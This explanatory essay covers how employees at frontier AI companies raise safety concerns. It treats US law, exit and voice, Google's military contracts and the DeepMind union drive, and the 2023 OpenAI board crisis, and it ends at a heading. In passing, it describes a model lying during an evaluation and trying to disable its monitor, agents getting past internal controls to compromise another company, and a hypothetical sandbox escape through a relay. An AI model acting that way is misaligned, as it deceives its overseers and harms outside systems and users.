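# How employees of AI companies raise concerns about AI risk, inside the company and in public

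## Why employees' conduct matters where the law says little

Employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes object to what their employers build, test or sell. Most of them probably do it quietly, in a meeting or a message to a manager. Others sign open letters, resign in protest, or take what they know to a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act on it. Such conduct matters especially at the frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms decide for themselves many questions that affect people who have no say in them, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, how tightly to isolate it during a test, and whether to tell anyone when it misbehaves.

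Some of these decisions fall into a governance gap, meaning that they have serious public consequences but no law or regulator effectively controls them, which leaves them to the company and its staff.

### The gap in United States law

On 16 September 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported that the US had no single federal law specifically for developers of highly capable AI. It also reported that no general rule required them to tell the public or a regulator if a model had tried to deceive users, evade restrictions or get into other computer systems, as long as this dangerous behaviour had not yet caused concrete harm.

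Some narrower rules do apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All fifty states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals a known security weakness or makes false claims about its safeguards. California requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone develop a biological weapon. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

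Each of these rules applies only under certain conditions, and a test can go badly without meeting any of them. Suppose a model lies about its actions during an evaluation and tries to disable the software that monitors it. If no personal data leaked, no customer was harmed and no investor would care, the company may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Senators were considering bills that would change this, but none had become law by mid-September 2026.

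The legal scholar Sonia Katyal (2026) argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article first published in 2019, that because state and federal legislators were reluctant to act, accountability would have to come partly from private industry, through codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Katyal was writing about discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring and credit, where companies knew how their systems worked and trade secrecy kept the public from finding out. Outsiders know even less about an unreleased model, because they cannot observe it in use.

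### Voice, exit and silence

The standard terms for what a dissatisfied insider can do, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examined how people respond when a firm or other organisation they depend on gets worse. In a later dictionary article, *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. For an employee, voice can be anything from a word with a manager to a public letter, and exit means leaving because of what the organisation does, or credibly threatening to.

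The remaining option is to stay and say nothing. Hirschman's third term was loyalty, the attachment that makes people slower to leave, and a loyal member may either speak up or wait for things to improve. Distinguishing silence from loyalty is useful because an employer who hears no objections cannot tell whether the staff agree or are afraid.

Hirschman noted that people can use both exit and voice. A manager has more reason to listen to an employee who might leave, but no longer has to listen once that employee has left. Hirschman worried in 1970 that the members who care most about quality leave first, so the organisation loses the people most likely to complain. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a small 2019 survey of British technology workers, which found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with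 5% of all technology workers. Belfield reads this as a sign that AI staff can credibly threaten to leave, but it also means that about one in six could no longer object from inside a company whose products had worried them.

### The argument from leverage

The case for paying attention to employees has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No law effectively controls some important decisions about the safety of AI systems.
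2. Staff see evidence of danger before regulators, journalists or the public do.
3. Staff have leverage, meaning that they can make it costly for a company to ignore them.
4. Therefore what staff do, including whether they keep quiet, changes what companies do.

US law as of September 2026 supports the opening premise well enough, at least for disclosure. The rest needs more care, and most relevant scholarship describes the industry between 2010 and 2020.

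### What staff know

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examined the 25 collective actions involving AI in an archive of more than 300 by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. Workers claimed a say on several grounds. Some were exposed to the harm themselves, such as delivery riders in China whose apps sent them against traffic on one-way streets. Others felt responsible for how their work was used. The most important ground for safety is closeness to the system, because people who build or test a system every day notice what it does.

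In one example, a client asked workers to label photographs of home interiors. Some of the pictures showed people naked or changing their clothes, and the workers wrote on an internal message board that these people might not know about the camera. People outside the project could not have raised the same concern unless someone had shown them the photographs.

Working closely with a technology also gives people a sense of what the evidence about it means. In 1986 a group that included fourteen employees of the telephone company AT&T and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for his planned missile defence system, known as Star Wars, would be too error-prone to run responsibly. They relied on programmers' general knowledge that large programs always contain bugs and that nobody can fully test software on that scale.

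Each employee sees only part of what happens at the company. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, citing research on accidents in complex systems, argue that even highly trained experts cannot fully oversee a system when no individual knows how all its components interact. An engineer who finds an alarming log entry may not know that another team fixed the fault last week. Worse, several people may each hold a piece of evidence that looks harmless on its own, so none of them has reason to speak up.

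Staff do not always see the evidence first. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment and misconduct after the *New York Times* reported a $90 million payout to a former executive. Staff are much more likely to see the evidence first when it concerns the behaviour of a model still being tested, because almost everyone who can observe the model works for the company or has its permission.

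### What gives them leverage

Employees have leverage when they can tell others what the company would prefer to keep private, and when their skills are scarce. Belfield, borrowing from labour economics, describes bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side when there is no agreement, and to bear one's own. AI researchers had strong bargaining power around 2019 because their employers depended on skilled people who were hard to replace, and sold products that needed constant upkeep. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in a 2019 interview that there were not enough researchers and that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

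It is hard to say how scarce skilled AI workers really were. Belfield collected estimates of the talent pool that range from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Belfield expected the supply to grow, which would reduce employees' bargaining power unless demand grew as quickly, and warned that their bargaining power would also fall if companies moved from research towards more routine implementation. These estimates and predictions predate AI models that can do much programming. If such models take over work that only a few engineers could once do, losing one of those engineers will hurt a company less. Bargaining power was also always uneven, and a contractor paid by the task to label data had almost none compared with a researcher with a doctorate.

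Employees also have discretion in how they do their work, though this gets less attention. Managers set the goal of a project and leave many of the details to the people doing it, who choose which tests to run, how long to run them and how prominently to report a bad result. An engineer can add a safeguard without asking anybody. Staff can also refuse a kind of work together, and Belfield suggests treating them as "veto players", actors whose agreement a change requires. A single engineer has no such veto if a colleague will do the work instead. In the dispute over military AI, Belfield thinks, managers and the US government seem to have believed that only they had to agree, and then found that employees had to agree too.

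Finally, AI researchers have public credibility, and politicians and journalists listen to them about AI. Belfield calls these researchers an epistemic community, political science's term for a network of experts with shared beliefs and a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. In April 2018 fifty researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they believed that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon said that it would do no such work. The signatories were refusing to collaborate with the institute, which is much safer than defying one's own employer. Employees have better information, but most have signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal the company's non-public information. Belfield considers these agreements and the lack of unions the main weakness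 in the staff's position. Credibility also suffers when experts disagree in public, as AI researchers often do about risk.

### Whether they use it, and to what effect

Employees' leverage does nothing for safety if they agree with the company or cannot afford to disagree. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which employees usually earn over several years. Those who leave lose whatever they have not yet earned. Someone whose savings are mostly in the employer's shares benefits financially when a release goes ahead on time. That person may still be sincere, but has more to lose by objecting. Vested equity, the part already earned, can have the opposite effect if employees can sell it, because someone with enough savings can afford to resign.

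Selection may matter more than pay. People who think it reckless to build frontier AI mostly do not apply for jobs building it, and employees who come to think so later tend to leave. The staff who remain are likely to share the company's view of the risk, so their silence is weak evidence that a decision is safe. For the same reason, an objection from them deserves more weight than usual. Both effects are inferences from how companies pay and hire, and Belfield did not measure either.

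Some companies employ people whose job is to raise objections. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide the handling of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone decides what to do, and the organisation or its staff respond. They say management typically controls the decision. It may consult the company's ethics specialists, but a specialist it overrules has no more power than any other worker and has to protest in the same ways. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers in the technology industry, discusses the criticism that in-house ethics work can lend a company legitimacy without constraining it, but also cites a warning against dismissing all such work as performance. It uses the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, which shrank ethics and trust-and-safety teams, as evidence that people are vulnerable when their standing depends entirely on one employer.

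It is easy to overestimate what employees achieve with their leverage. During the 2020 protests against police violence, Microsoft employees asked the company's leaders in a letter to cancel a contract with the Seattle police. The leaders ignored that demand. Soon afterwards, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition software to police departments. The letter may have helped, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The protests were widespread, IBM and Amazon had just announced restrictions of their own, and Microsoft's president mentioned both companies when explaining the decision.

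The archive behind Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's study also cannot show how often employees succeed, because it holds only actions that the press reported, mostly in English and mostly in North America. It would miss a concern that a manager resolved quickly or that an employee never raised. It does support the claim that staff can sometimes change a decision.

### An engineer with a doubt

In an invented case, an engineer at a frontier AI company in California is preparing a test of a new model's hacking ability, due to start on Thursday. The model will work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. The engineer notices that the sandbox fetches software through a relay server, and believes that a capable model could use the relay to reach the open internet. OpenAI reported a similar incident in July 2026, saying that its agents had got past internal controls and compromised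 the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. The manager looks at the relay, thinks its filters are good enough, and wants to keep to the schedule. No law stops the test. The California rule described above concerns what the company publishes about its risk assessments, and nothing has happened yet that anyone would have to report.

Some made-up figures show why two reasonable people might disagree here. Suppose both put the chance of an escape at one in twenty, and the damage to other companies and their users at $40 million if it happens. The expected damage is then $2 million. Postponing the test for a week costs the company $500,000, so waiting is better for everyone taken together. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss from going ahead is $200,000, which makes going ahead cheaper for the company than waiting. The engineer, meanwhile,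 holds $600,000 in unvested shares and would gain nothing personally from a delay.

The risks in the table include retaliation, which means punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, exclusion or loss of pay.

| Route | Who hears | What the engineer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody | Nothing at work for now; a share of the blame if the model gets out |
| Manager | Someone who already disagrees, perhaps the rest of the team | A name for slowing things down; a poorer performance review |
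| Formal channel | A safety, security or compliance team, or whoever runs the company's hotline | A soured relationship with the manager, who may guess the source; retaliation that is hard to prove |
| Board | Directors with the power to overrule executives | A name for going over people's heads; the directors may simply pass the matter back to management |
| Regulator | A state or federal agency | Dismissal or a lawsuit if no whistleblower statute covers the report |
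| Press | Journalists, then the public, competitors and anyone who might exploit the flaw | Dismissal, a claim for breach of the confidentiality agreement, trouble finding the next job |
| Resignation | Managers and colleagues; the public only if the engineer speaks out | Salary, unvested shares, and any say over the next test |

Only some of these options could make a difference by Thursday. The manager could change the plan in an hour, and a security team with authority over the network could do it in a day. A board may not meet for weeks. A regulator would first have to find a rule that applies, and one might if the company had told customers that its test systems were sealed. The law forbids employers to punish someone for making a protected disclosure, but whether the engineer's report is one depends on the statute and on exactly what the engineer says, which would be hard to work out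 in three days. A newspaper story would probably appear after the test had finished, though it might affect the next one. Resigning would not change the relay, and the company would lose someone who was worried about it.

The engineer might also be wrong, since the network team may block the relay's outgoing traffic at a point the engineer cannot see. That is a good reason to start by asking the manager to have the network team confirm the block in writing before the test begins. This request uses the engineer's knowledge and discretion, takes the company almost no effort if the manager is right, and doesn't rule out any other way of raising the concern. If the manager refuses, the obvious next step is the formal channel, where the engineer can report a definite refusal.

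If the engineer gets a bad review in the spring, colleagues may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the question about the relay was the cause, and keep their own doubts to themselves. Silence caused by fear of the same treatment is called a chilling effect.

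## Google workers and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

An employer can punish one engineer who objects much more easily than several thousand who sign the same letter. Google's staff have protested together over military contracts since 2018, when the company gave one up. In 2026 a similar protest failed to stop a much broader agreement, and some staff in London turned to trade unions.

### Project Maven

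In March 2018, journalists revealed that Google was involved in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking that Google cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by early April, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

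The signatories thought Google "should not be in the business of war" and warned that the contract would damage its brand and its ability to compete for talent. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they said the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work did not make the contract any less risky for Google, given its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its direct reach into billions of lives.

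Nearly a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told its staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to forgo other military AI work. Soon afterwards Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left DeepMind over a different contract, credits these principles with Google's decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

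The staff protest is by far the most plausible explanation for Google's retreat, though press coverage, including coverage of the letter, added to the pressure. The staff got less than they had asked for, since the principles ruled out weapons but left other military work open. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and US forces have reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

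### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google published new principles without the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Turner says Hassabis later insisted to staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner countered that a real principle rules something out beforehand and still holds when breaking it looks worthwhile. Employees will find it much harder to check a contract against a balancing test than against a list of banned uses when the company does the weighing and keeps the details private.

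By then management had already become less receptive. In 2021 Google had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2024 it fired dozens of employees who protested against it. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of the lab, asked its leaders to deny military users access to its technology. DeepMind's staff had a particular grievance because Google had promised, when it bought the lab in 2014, that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Months later, some of them told *Time* that they had received no meaningful response, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Google said that the Israeli contract was not directed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

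### The letters of early 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut the company off and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

Employees at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, took its side in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google signed in the first days (The Decoder, 2026), and the total was close to 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). They asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. They believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). A company that expects its rivals to give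 in has little reason to hold out alone, so it helps if staff at each company can show that the others also face resistance.

OpenAI signed its own deal the same week. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, left over the dispute. After staff protests and a customer boycott, the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI later revised the contract but did not withdraw from it.

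At Google, Turner tried a narrower approach. Turner reasoned that the company could tolerate losing a hundred engineers but not a few stars, and organised a petition from about 250 colleagues to one of those stars, the chief scientist Jeff Dean. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, alongside other employees of its competitors. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that the brief reminded Pentagon officials of 2018 and made some of them worry that Google might back out again. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis referred Turner to two senior policy staff to discuss the proposal. Turner never received their assessment, but says they may have had a legitimate reason for not providing it.

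### The April letter and Google's deal

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, as Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* reported. Classified military networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with its models. The signatories concluded that only a blanket refusal would be safe.

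News that Google had signed broke the same day. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The agreement lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose and gives Google no veto. According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), it says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts consider that wording unenforceable. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

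The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. A spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company still opposed the use of AI in domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Google also says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, gives staff channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after such a review, but points out that nobody can review uses the company will never hear about.

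Turner resigned in June, as did a Google director, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Dean had left by August, though nothing public connects that departure to the deal. In October two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work. Liguori also published a DeepMind employment contract with a non-disparagement clause that bans criticism of the company for life, even criticism based on public facts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses. The resignations are not known to have changed the Pentagon contract.

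### Who should decide

Hassabis defends the change of policy by arguing that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. Pentagon officials say they need the freedom to use commercial AI for all lawful purposes, within US law and military procedure, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Altman has criticised companies that turn away from democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The case for working with the military is serious, because voters can remove a government but not Google's engineers, and armed forces that depend on a supplier's moral approval may lose a tool when they most need it.

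The employees could reply that they were only asking Google to decline a sale, as any company may. Seven other suppliers had signed up, so a refusal by Google would not have dictated military policy, though it might not have prevented much harm either. The argument for deferring to elected government is also weaker where the law has not kept up. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. If Congress had settled that question, a contract for "any lawful purpose" would be much easier to defend. In the meantime, Google could have offered the Pentagon its models with enforceable limits, as Turner proposed, though Anthropic's experience suggests the Pentagon might have refused.

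### Why the pressure worked in 2018 and not in 2026

Collective protest can cost a company money. Good candidates may go elsewhere, experienced staff may leave, and those who stay can slow down or stop working. DeepMind employees have discussed "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Liguori later regretted that staff had not gone on strike. Publicity can also drive away customers, and in Google's case it seems to have unsettled the Pentagon.

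All of this depends on managers believing that more trouble will follow. They had better reason to believe it in 2018, when four times as many people signed, out of a much smaller workforce. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said layoffs and companies' hope that AI might replace engineers had since weakened employees. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the 2026 deal because the company had never clearly told them.

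Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it gave up one contract. In 2026 the Pentagon had just tried to shut Anthropic out of military supply chains altogether, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted the terms. That may explain the different outcome better than any change in the workforce, though two cases are too few to separate the causes. The 2018 victory may also have made later ones harder, since managers as well as workers learned from it.

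### The union at DeepMind

Managers can ignore a letter, but an employer must negotiate with a union that wins legal recognition. The union continues after its original organisers leave, and it can call a strike and speak for members who want to stay anonymous.

In early May 2026, 98% of the DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted to seek recognition for it and another union, Unite. Only union members voted, although headlines said DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionise. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". The workers wanted Google to end Israeli and US military use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

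On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. A CWU official said Google had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that decides union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. At the start of December staff were still waiting for the ballot, which would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

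They could lose a recognition vote. In late November, UK staff at the video game company Rockstar voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition*. A third union, Prospect, has an agreement to meet and recruit about 7,000 other Google employees in Britain. According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, the agreement excludes DeepMind and gives Prospect no right to bargain, and Google says it signed to comply with a new employment law.

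### What labour law protects

Even if the DeepMind unions win recognition, Google may not have to discuss its work with the Pentagon with them. Under the UK's statutory procedure, an employer that recognises a union must bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, unless it agrees to cover more. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers are relying on this limit.

The law on strikes is broader, but probably not broad enough. It protects a union from being sued only in a "trade dispute", which must be wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal held that a union's threat to block the broadcast of a football final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid, was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contractual right not to work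 on such broadcasts. In 1982 Lord Cross, in the House of Lords, rejected the idea that a union could turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute simply by demanding a new contract term. The DeepMind workers' demand for a right to refuse projects is close to the contractual right Denning described, so it is probably a safer basis for a strike than a demand to cancel the contracts.

UK law also forbids employers to dismiss people for union activity, but employers and workers may disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Rockstar sacked 31 union members in 2025, saying that they had shared confidential details of its games. The workers say they were sacked for organising, and a tribunal has yet to rule.

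In the United States the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". The protest has to be connected to their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court protected a union newsletter about the minimum wage and a state labour law, but said that the connection could become too remote for the Act to apply. In 1953 it had upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning that they were in a dispute with it over a new labour contract. A letter in which employees only ask Google to keep Gemini away from the military looks more like those leaflets, and they would have a stronger claim to protection if they also asked for the right to turn down the work. The Act excludes supervisors, so it probably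 does not protect most of the directors and vice presidents who signed in April.

Even workers the Act covers may get little help from it. The law professor Kate Andrias says employers can delay recognition for months or years and face very weak penalties for illegally firing organisers (*The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*). She still thinks AI engineers could win a say through collective bargaining, as Hollywood's writers and actors did when they struck for rules on how studios use AI. But those rules covered the members' own scripts, voices and likenesses, which are much closer to pay and conditions than a Pentagon contract is.

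## OpenAI's staff and the return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman returned within days. No other protest by AI workers has had the support of so much of a company's staff or succeeded so quickly. The directors it defeated were responsible for putting OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

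### The board's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. It told investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, as its lawyers noted in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking staff or investors, including Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary.

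By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors held no equity in the company, according to the statement OpenAI (2023) published when Altman left, so they had no shares that could lose value if they slowed the company down.

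The case against Altman came from senior staff. Sutskever described it under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then sent the independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. This whistleblowing to the board succeeded at first, when the board fired Altman.

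### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned within hours. Murati became interim chief executive.

Investors and OpenAI's executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic, a rival company, in charge of OpenAI, but Sutskever recalls that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

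In the letter that circulated on Monday, staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", demanded their resignation and warned that the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By that night 747 of the 770 employees had signed (97%, though usually reported as 95%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever, who between them had supplied the evidence against Altman, both signed.

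Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. Altman at first gave up his board seat and agreed to an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 the company said the investigation had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

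### How a threat to leave defeated the board

OpenAI's board could choose who ran the company, but it could not make employees stay. Most employers can withstand protest resignations because people leave a few at a time and have to find new jobs. Microsoft solved the problem of finding new jobs for OpenAI's staff. Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, it had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and much of the staff, according to testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported by The American Bazaar. Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google, Courthouse News reported.

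Leaving OpenAI one at a time was difficult, and the letter dealt with this by showing employees how many others might go, without committing anyone who signed to anything. An engineer who was happy to stay at a healthy OpenAI had much less reason to stay at one that had lost half its researchers and whose shares might be worth very little. The situation was more like a bank run than the prisoner's dilemma that *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion, compared it to, because leaving made sense for employees who expected the others to leave.

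Mass resignation would also have taken the work out of the board's control. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in Sutskever's account, that it would be consistent. Many employees were appalled, but the mission was to make the technology benefit humanity, and closing a company could conceivably serve that. The problem with this argument was that the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer had made the directors reconsider how best to serve the mission, according to California Insider.

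Meanwhile the directors were losing allies. Sutskever changed sides after Microsoft made its offer and most staff threatened to quit. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", he testified, according to *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, apparently to pressure the board, as South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported.

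The staff may have been bluffing about leaving for Microsoft. *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (DailyAI, 2023), which summarised reporting by Business Insider, says that many did not want to work there because they thought it slow and bureaucratic. Some said afterwards that the letter had been a bargaining chip. Wccftech reported, also second-hand, that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and that one employee doubted this would replace their lost equity. The Irish Times reported that the directors were prepared to test whether people would really quit. The directors gave way without doing so, because they would have lost the company if the threat had been real.

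Staff had outside help. Microsoft made the threat credible, and Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm was understood to have helped draft the letter. But investors had pushed all weekend for Altman's return without success, so the letter was probably necessary, even if it would not have been enough without Microsoft.

### Why they signed

Employees were certainly thinking about money, because they were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was not due to close until the beginning of December, two weeks away, and nobody had been paid yet, so employees had a financial reason to want Altman's firing reversed.

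In 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits suggested that financial stakes had motivated the letter. OpenAI told the state's attorney general that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". In Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a former employee who had signed the letter called the denial "a blatant lie" and said people had millions of dollars at stake and kept asking one another what would happen to the sale. But OpenAI was denying that money was the only motive, and the former employee's account does not show that it was. The former employee also said many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" but thought the company would die if they didn't sign.

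That also makes the letter poor evidence of loyalty to Altman. Some staff were plainly devoted to him, and a few senior people resigned before the letter existed. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was "united" and that "This is not a civil war", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). But Brown was campaigning at the time, and the former employee's account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the person giving it.

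Distrust of the board is easier to explain. The board had removed a popular chief executive at the height of the company's success, given a one-sentence reason and refused to elaborate. Even an employee who cared about neither shares nor Altman could reasonably have concluded that these directors should not be in charge.

Staff also faced pressure from colleagues to sign. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* said they knew several people who did not fully support the letter but signed because they felt "overwhelming pressure", though the commenter guessed that they were a minority. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but staff did have an incentive to sign. Once 90% of staff have signed a public letter, anyone can work out who hasn't, and those people will have to work for the chief executive if he comes back. The ballot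 that DeepMind's unions have applied for would be secret, which is one reason to trust its result more.

Some people known for their work on AI risk appear not to have signed the letter, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. All four had left the company by mid-May 2024. They did not necessarily side with the board. Leike, who co-led with Sutskever the team working on controlling future superhuman AI, separately called on the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner objected that the letter did not demand an independent new board, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI #8*. Only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, so most of OpenAI's safety staff probably signed.

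### A rescue or a disabled safeguard

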